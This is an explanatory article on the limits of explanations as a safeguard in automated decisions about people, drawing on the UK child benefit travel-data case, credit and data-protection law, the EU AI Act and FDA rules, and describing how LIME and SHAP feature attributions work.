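# The limits of explanations as a safeguard against harm from automated decisions

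## Automated decisions, their risks and the explanations offered for them

Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and benefit agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. The software uses a model, a procedure that turns facts about a person into a score, a category or a prediction. Some models are short rules that an official wrote down. Others contain millions of numbers that a computer adjusted to fit past cases, which nobody can interpret directly. An explanation is information for a person about why a model produced a particular output. Organisations often offer explanations as a safeguard, in the belief that someone who can see why the software gave a patient or a borrower a particular score will notice when it is wrong. Whether this works depends on what went wrong, who reads the explanation and what that person can do about the error.

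### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone, or that a human makes by following the software's output without real review. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated their credit standing as insufficient.

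The part of the definition about humans matters because an organisation can always have somebody press "approve" without considering the decision. Under Article 22A of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in March 2026. To be meaningfully involved under this guidance, a human must review each decision before it takes effect, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. Carrying out spot checks or having designed the system is not enough. A factory is therefore making automated decisions if it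 lets software set each worker's pay by predicted productivity, but not if a manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness.

Decision support is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a human who makes the decision. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five English hospital trusts in which software checked 93,326 chest X-rays for abnormalities while radiology staff still wrote the reports. Moving suspicious X-rays up the queue, the change the trial was testing, did not speed up diagnosis. The software's findings differed in some way from the report's on 30.3% of the X-rays. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. But of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software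 had marked abnormal and the report had called normal, and 22 had the reverse.

So a clinician who always followed this software would investigate thousands of findings that need no action, and one who always ignored it would miss some cancers. A hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, which psychologists also call automation bias. The most direct measure of protection against it is the correct override rate, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the human rejects the advice and decides correctly. If the software is wrong about 20 patients, and a doctor rejects its advice for 12 of them but reaches the right diagnosis for only 9, the correct override rate is 9 in 20, or 45%.

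### How these decisions harm people

The most obvious cause of harm is wrong input data. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,800 families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, gives the fullest account in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The records came mainly from details that carriers collect before departure, so they included passengers who booked but never travelled. Among them was a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article in the Northern Ireland news outlet The Detail. It reported that about 13,700 families wrongly lost payments and 9,600 were ineligible.

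A model can also be inaccurate for a particular patient or hospital even when its data are correct. Developers usually report average accuracy, which can hide conditions that the software detects badly. Woznitza and colleagues found that, among X-rays where the software and the report had disagreed, the software had missed 35 of 75 cavities (hollow spaces in the lung) but only 284 of 2,219 cases with signs of fluid around the lung. Its miss rates across all X-rays may well differ, but the gap matters to a patient with a cavity. Moving a model to a hospital with different scanners and patients can create similar gaps.

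An average error rate can likewise conceal differences between groups. If software wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, its error rate is 5%. But if 30 of those refusals are among 900 majority applicants and 20 are among 100 minority applicants, the groups' error rates are about 3% and 20%. In the child benefit case, the disadvantaged group was people in Northern Ireland. Many fly out from an airport there and return through Ireland and across the land border, and the matching flagged some of them as having never returned.

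Models can also become outdated. A credit model fitted to years of low interest rates will misjudge borrowers once rates rise, and the score won't show that this has happened. Clinicians seem to be aware of the risk. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites earlier interviews in which medical practitioners wanted to know how recently the developers had trained a model.

Finally, an organisation can use a correct score for the wrong purpose. A hospital might predict accurately which patients will miss an appointment, then use that prediction to decide who deserves an appointment. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such problems as failures of validity, which in social science means whether a measure captures what its user thinks it captures. The travel records had this defect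 as well as containing errors. According to the National Audit Office, the Home office, which supplied the records, had advised HMRC that they alone could not establish where a person lives.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model, also called a glass-box or white-box model, is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, which serves as the explanation. One example is a points score that adds two points for age over 75 and one for high blood pressure.

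A black box is a model that nobody can read directly, so a separate method has to compute an explanation after the fact. These post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model because they typically approximate what it did.

A feature attribution gives each input factor a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The phone customer might learn that a short credit history lowered the score by 40 points and a steady income raised it by 15.

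A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. On a chest X-ray it might show a red patch over the upper left lung.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the operator might tell the customer that the answer would have been yes with one fewer unpaid bill.

A free-text explanation gives reasons in ordinary prose. A language model (software that generates text) can write such explanations for its own outputs. They read much like a colleague's account of a decision, whether or not they match how the model produced the output.

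Any post-hoc explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the standard terms "faithful" and "plausible" to separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that the model never used.

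Readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that surveys such tests, notes that their results can vary across tasks and models, and treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

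### Three kinds of reader

An early paper, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), put an insurance company's staff, director and clients into one community of "users". But the clerk who applies a risk score and the client who pays more because of it want different things from an explanation, and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with users, separates them.

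The developer needs to find and repair faults in the model, and can use detailed explanations and examine thousands of cases together. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial.

A professional user, such as a doctor, loan officer or caseworker, must decide whether to accept a system's output in one person's case. To decide, they need more than the reasons for that prediction. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, who also stressed the importance of the model's background. The interviews suggested that feature scores can lose credibility because they are so simple.

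People affected by an automated decision need to know whether it was right and, if not, how to get it changed. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what these people want to know, concludes that current explanations rarely meet their needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation regulators and auditors demand may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

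Most professional users and most people affected are non-expert users, meaning they have no training in machine learning. A heart surgeon is a non-expert in this sense.

### Five conditions for preventing harm

For an explanation to stop a wrong or unfair decision from hurting someone, five things have to hold.

1. The explanation is faithful. Otherwise the reader is examining reasons that played no part in the output.
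2. It shows the fault that matters. A correct list of the factors behind a score may contain no hint that one of the factors is false, or that the model errs more often for people like this one.
3. The reader understands it, which includes reading it at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a user study whose designers had wrongly assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail.
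4. The reader then decides better. For a doctor this means overriding wrong advice and keeping right advice; for a refused borrower it means contesting the decision on the right ground.
5. The person affected can change the outcome, through a route that is open, quick enough and within their means.

If a doctor catches an error before anyone acts on it, the patient does not need the fifth condition to hold. When software decides alone, the person affected is the only one who reads the explanation, and all five conditions must hold for that person. Suppose each holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. These numbers are invented and real failures probably cluster, but an explanation can meet each condition fairly often and still fail to prevent most of the harm.

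An explanation could help people make better decisions even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would decide better with this heat map, although none of the highlights show how the model reached its output. But to build it on purpose, a designer would already have to know which outputs were wrong. If a weaker link between the highlights and the model's accuracy arose by chance, it might help the average user, but it would not help anyone find out what the fault is.

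### The conditions in the child benefit case

The rule behind HMRC's child benefit checks was very easy to understand. The Home Office matched claimants against travel records and identified those who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK before opening an enquiry. For the larger 2025 rollout, HMRC dropped that step and kept only simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died. It suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry. The National Audit Office does not call these suspensions automated decisions, but they meet the definition because nobody weighed evidence of residence before payment stopped.

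Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. Two years later she received a letter about information the authorities held, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. If the letter had given a plausible but unfaithful reason, such as a routine review of older claims, she would have had no cause to mention Portugal, and the false record would have gone uncorrected.

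A faithful reason would have been something like "our records show that you left the UK and did not return". That describes the match correctly but omits the fault, which is that a booking counted as a departure. Vincent could still have spotted the error because she knew where she had been, but a caseworker would have needed to know how the records were produced.

Claimants also had difficulty understanding the letters. Those whose records showed travel to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions, while those who had travelled elsewhere received a six-page letter. HMRC believes that most claimants received the longer version. It had not asked its own customer service specialists to help design either letter.

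Even if a caseworker had understood all this, she would have needed other evidence to check the match against. In the pilot, staff got this evidence from the payroll search and removed 12% of the matches before contacting anyone. HMRC staffed the rollout with temporary workers, judged the search too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

Claimants could send evidence, ask for a reconsideration or appeal, but their payments had already stopped, and HMRC's practice was to end payments altogether for people who did not reply. Of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour, HMRC had completed about 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. A family that fully understood the mistake could still go weeks without the money.

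HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million gross, and the National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep using such data but manage the risks better. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start, took Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland out of the matching, and gave everyone a month to reply before suspending payment. It also simplified the forms, the only one of these changes that affected what claimants had to read.

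## Why explanation is often the first safeguard chosen

HMRC repaired its child benefit checks mainly by changing the data and the order of the steps. Many organisations begin with an explanation instead. The law requires some of them to give a reason to the people they refuse. Others choose explanation because it costs less than the alternatives, or because the staff who will use the software have asked for it.

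### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and two years later gave refused applicants a right to learn the reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected that lenders who had to give reasons would find it harder to discriminate, and that applicants refused because of a mistaken record could get the record corrected.

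Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot just tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The official commentary suggests ways to find the reasons when a lender bases the decision on a points score. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for length of credit history, 20 for recent payments and 55 for income, and people who only just passed averaged 70, 45 and 60. The gaps are 40, 25 and 5, so the lender would list length of credit history first and recent payments second.

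This is effectively a feature attribution, and it is easy to compute because a points score has a separate number for each factor. For a black box, the lender needs a post-hoc method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not base credit decisions on a model so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for them. It also warned that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to check the accuracy of the approximations. The bureau added in a second circular, in 2023, that a lender may not tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason was something else.

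In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so lenders can't assume its earlier views are still its policy. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

The duty to give reasons is better at exposing false data than a bad model. Someone who has never missed a payment will know that something is wrong if the notice lists "delinquent accounts". But a lender can name a factor without describing how it counted, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning that the score predicts badly for people who have recently moved.

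### The disputed right to explanation in the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, treats explanation as part of data protection. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals do not create rights.

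Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that such a right was coming. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. Part of their argument was about timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time an organisation obtains somebody's data, when it usually hasn't decided anything, so it can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues thought those words should have the same meaning. They also pointed out that Parliament had proposed putting the right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in a non-binding recital.

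Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it. A general description of a scoring system does little to help a borrower decide whether to contest a particular refusal. The Court of Justice largely agreed with this view in its 2025 ruling on the Austrian phone contract.

Article 22 still left a large gap for decisions in which a human took some part. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe the common view that the article did not apply if a human's involvement guaranteed a review of the individual case. On this view, the article would not cover decisions by a reviewer who looked at every case but relied too much on the software.

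The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in late 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that computing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company's choice to enter, carry out or end a contract depends heavily on that score. In such cases, the applicant is still protected even if a bank clerk signs the refusal.

### The AI Act and its changed timetable

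The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses explanations to serve two groups. Articles 13 and 14 are meant to help the organisation that uses a high-risk system (the "deployer"), while Article 86 is for the person affected by the decision.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the output when they should. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid, alongside an understanding of the system's limits. A heat map alone would meet little of what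 either article requires.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, public benefits, credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which EU law regulates as a medical device and the Act covers through Annex I. A patient therefore has no claim under Article 86 when such software misreads their scan.

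Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that lawmakers deliberately made it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, so that it could cover decisions in which a human relied on the software. Consumer groups had lobbied for it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who do not know why a decision was made cannot challenge it. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), available on the Austrian social ministry's website, likewise says that an explanation is often the first step towards compensation or a lawsuit. On this view, an explanation protects people by letting them use their other rights.

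Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems and set out the main duties of suppliers and deployers.

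| Provision | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Information and oversight tools for the deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| Article 26(11) | Notice to people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected, on request | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

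Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amending regulation does not change it. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act, gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a briefing by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that the delay covers everything. On a simple reading, then, a borrower who is refused a loan can already demand an explanation.

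The problem with that reading is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Annex III already lists the systems, but Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the postponement, concluded that a listed system must also be high-risk under Article 6. If a supplier can properly exempt its system under Article 6, for example because it only does preparatory work, the people affected lose the right to an explanation.

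The other problem is that, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Every system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so read literally, the rule leaves Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until then. A bank that never redesigns its credit model might avoid the article for good. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The literal reading seems more natural, but a court could treat the rule as a grace period for the technical requirements only, since the recital explaining it is mostly about selling further copies of an existing product.

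Even if the right already exists, people may not know when to use it, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system was involved is in Article 26, which is postponed. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request wherever the decision counts as automated. However, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that Parliament was still considering a separate draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

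Australia has chosen a much lighter requirement. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy principles must disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially and directly informs, decisions that could significantly affect people. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that the policy must list the kinds of personal information and the kinds of decision involved. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count as software. Someone refused a loan could learn from the policy that the lender uses a scoring program, but not which facts lowered their score.

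### Lighter regulation for reviewable medical software

In American medicine, an explanation can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and makers of many devices must submit evidence before selling them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or published guidelines, and must support or advise health professionals rather than patients. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

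The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, sets out what such a review would need. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose and inputs, its logic in plain language, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. They should also tell the user what relevant information is missing for the patient. This gives a doctor much more information than a ranked list of factors would. For example, if she learns that the developer validated the software on adults, she has a reason to doubt its advice about a child.

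So a program that recommends antibiotics from a patient's test results and cites the guideline it applied may be exempt from device regulation. Chest X-ray software cannot be exempt, however well it explains its results, because it analyses images. A program that warns of an emergency also cannot be exempt if the emergency is too urgent for anyone to review the basis of the warning.

The exemption gives developers a strong reason to provide explanations. But qualifying depends on what the software enables a clinician to review, and the developer does not have to show that clinicians do review it or that they catch the software's mistakes. If the software qualifies, the FDA also receives no device application in which it could examine the software's accuracy. The main check on the product is then a busy doctor who has been given the explanation, and there may be no evidence that she can catch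 the mistakes.

### Cost, familiarity and demand

Explanations would be popular even without these laws. A hospital can add post-hoc explanations to a model it has already bought without changing the model's predictions. If the hospital replaces the model or retrains it on data from local patients, it has to repeat any tests it ran before the model went live, and it may also need the supplier's consent.

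An explanation also needs no outcome data (records of what eventually happened to the people concerned), so a vendor can demonstrate one in a sales meeting on the first day, using a single case. To measure a model's accuracy, a hospital has to find out which patients turned out to have the disease, which can take years. Lenders have a worse problem, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The correct override rate is even harder to measure, because it requires known errors and a record of what staff did about them.

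Explanation also looks familiar as a safeguard. Doctors write down why they suspect a disease, and officials give reasons when they refuse a benefit, so showing the reasons for a score seems to hold software to the same professional custom. But the resemblance is partly superficial. A doctor who says she refused an operation because of a patient's weak heart can expect a colleague to ask how she treated the last patient with a weak heart, so her reason commits her to some consistency. A post-hoc explanation of a single output doesn't constrain the model's output in the next case.

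Clinicians often ask for explanations. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed staff in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know when the model was uncertain and which of a patient's features had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement.

Like the Dutch clinicians in Röber and colleagues' interviews, the 21 pathologists in *"Hello AI"* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) cared about a model's background. Before working with a diagnostic assistant, they wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do, and how cautious it was, as they would know about a colleague. Most of these are facts about the system as a whole, which the hospital could put on a single page but an explanation of one prediction wouldn't contain.

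Experience may also reduce the demand for explanations. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians who were already using a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Most did not think they needed to understand how the model worked to use it. They had come to trust it by seeing it perform on their own patients and by knowing that others had validated it. Samples this small cannot be used to estimate how many clinicians hold each view. Clinicians may also ask for things that don't help them, and only experiments can establish what does. Still, hospitals should not conclude from the interviews that their staff want only feature scores.

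### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The research behind many of these explanations grew quickly after 2016, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called Explainable AI. Military analysts and operators were starting to receive recommendations from models that nobody could interpret. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but no less accurate, so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

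The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Most of its teams built explainable systems for tasks such as answering questions about images or controlling a simulated vehicle. A separate team reviewed the psychology of explanation. DARPA required the builders to test their explanations on people, which many researchers in the field weren't doing. It had them measure whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, and performed the task better with its help.

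*DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), written by the programme's managers, gives a mixed account of its results. Users generally preferred a system with explanations to one without, but their performance improved less reliably. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and those that took too much effort to interpret could make users do worse. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. Because they had some reason to judge their own programme generously, their caution about performance is more credible than their report of what users preferred.

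Later criticism concerns how explanations are presented. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that researchers had mostly built systems that give a recommendation and then justify it. People who receive an answer first tend to accept it without much thought or ignore it. He proposes that software instead give evidence for and against each option the user is considering, and leave the user to choose. A doctor weighing two diagnoses would see the evidence for and against each, with no preferred answer on the screen. This is a reasonable response to over-reliance, but it takes the reader longer, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may not accept that.

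The programme left a large set of methods and a demand that researchers test them on users. The methods have unsurprisingly spread further than the testing, since an organisation can adopt a method in an afternoon by installing some code, but each new group of readers needs a new test.

### Moving responsibility to the reader

An explanation gives its reader something to check, but it can also let the organisation blame that reader for a bad decision. Green (2022) argues this most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies from several countries that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require staff to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful, which often includes being able to understand the output.

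Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge the quality of a model's advice and override good advice as well as bad. The policies then add to the harm, because an agency can defend a flawed model by pointing to the human who oversees it. When a decision goes wrong, the caseworker who followed the software gets the blame, although she did not choose it and had no means to test it. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

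An explanation can make it easier to blame a caseworker for approving a wrong score. Without one, she can say that she had nothing to go on, but if the screen listed five reasons, her manager can ask why she didn't notice that one of them was false. The explanation makes it look as though she had a fair chance to catch the error, even though she may have had two minutes for the case and no access to the underlying records.

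Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve that justification. He does not conclude that humans should leave the process, but by his standard an agency that relies on explanations would have to show that its own caseworkers catch more errors with them than without them. His argument depends heavily on experiments on human performance, and it would weaken if better explanations or training changed the results. But an agency that has never tested its oversight couldn't use that possibility as a defence.

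Some philosophers and lawyers reply that this is the wrong standard for judging explanations. They argue that an institution with power over people owes them reasons, even if nobody makes a better decision as a result. *Is explainable AI intrinsically valuable?* (Colaner, 2022) argues that explanations can matter for their own sake, partly because of what people's dignity requires. Someone who loses a benefit and never learns why has suffered an indignity, even if the decision was correct.

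Vredenburgh (2022) gives a more practical version of the argument in *The Right to Explanation*. People need to know the rules that govern them so that they can plan their lives and defend their interests, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy. A worker who knows that an employer's software rewards punctuality can arrive earlier, or argue that punctuality is a bad measure of her work. Both options would be worth having even if explanations never reduced the employer's error rate.

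This is a good reason to give explanations, but not to count them as protection against errors. An agency can owe a claimant both reasons and accurate records, and giving her the reasons does not fulfill its duty to keep accurate records. The argument also makes faithfulness more important. If an unfaithful explanation improved a doctor's decisions, a hospital concerned only with errors might keep it. But a claimant who is owed the reason for a decision has not received it if the reason she is given is false, even if she is satisfied with the letter.

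## Explanations that score each input factor

A lender that uses a black-box model has to estimate how much each factor contributed to a refusal before it can give the borrower a true reason. It does this by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. LIME and SHAP are the most popular methods, and both produce a score for each factor, called a feature attribution.

### How LIME works

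*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply across very similar cases. To explain the prediction for one case, LIME therefore builds a small formula that imitates the model only near that case.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu. The user gives LIME the model and the patient's record. LIME then:

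1. rewrites the record as a list of items that are present or absent, such as sneezing and headache
2. creates several thousand altered records by removing items at random
3. runs the model on each altered record
4. gives more weight to the altered records that are most like the original
5. fits a weighted sum of a few items to the model's predictions.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

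In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here x is the case, f is the model, and g is a candidate formula from a family G of simple formulas, usually weighted sums. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the formula to a fixed number of factors. The imitation error is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

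where the sum covers all the altered cases z, and z′ is the present-or-absent version of z. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the two cases, and σ is a width that controls how quickly the weight falls as the cases become less alike.

Someone has to choose the width of the neighborhood around the case, the number of factors and what it means to "remove" a factor such as income. The random sampling adds some uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it. They suggested estimating how well the weighted sum fits and showing the user the result. A reader who sees only the list of factors isn't warned when the fit is poor.

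The best evidence for LIME in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced it, comes from a model that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model was right on 94% of the messages its developers had held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. A rough explanation is useful here because a developer can confirm the fault by counting words.

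### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the factors as the members and the model's output as the earnings. In effect, the method reveals an applicant's factors to the model one at a time and credits each factor with the change in the output when it appears. That change may depend on which factors the model already has, so the method averages it over every possible order.

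The Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

In this formula, n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The sum covers every such set. The value function v(S) gives the score when the model has only the factors in S, so the term in square brackets is the change in score from adding i. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the n factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

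Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so v(S) has to fill in the missing values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe two common ways to do this. The observational version averages the model's output over people who share the known values. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole population, whether or not they fit the known ones. Suppose a model uses debt but ignores postcode, and people in some postcodes have more debt. The observational version can credit postcode with part of the score, while the interventional version gives it zero. An applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood would get different answers from the two versions.

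Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP by proving that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The factors' values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a base value, a missing factor must get zero, and a factor's value must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), however, adds a symmetry condition to its version of the theorem. The uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen the value function, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice can change the results substantially.

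Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of factors grows, because n factors have 2ⁿ possible sets. Seven factors have 128 sets, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually works from a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, however, a method called TreeSHAP can quickly compute exact values for one particular value function.

When a score is a weighted sum of independent factors, a factor's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The commentary on Regulation B suggests a similar calculation for points-based scores. Harder problems arise when factors interact.

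### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 10 risk points for a late payment alone, 20 for high debt alone, 60 for both and 0 for neither. The lender refuses anyone with 30 points or more, so it refuses an applicant who has both.

We can first measure her score from a case with neither a late payment nor high debt, which scores 0. The late payment raises the score from 0 to 10 if it is added first and from 20 to 60 if it is added second, an average increase of 25. High debt raises the score by 20 if it is added first and by 50 if it is added second, an average of 35. The two averages add up to her score of 60, and high debt is the main reason for the refusal because its average is larger.

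The explanation changes if the starting point is a person who has high debt but paid on time, and who therefore scores 20. The applicant has the same debt, so debt adds nothing in either order and its value is 0. The late payment adds 40 in either order. The late payment is now the main reason, and debt is no longer on the list.

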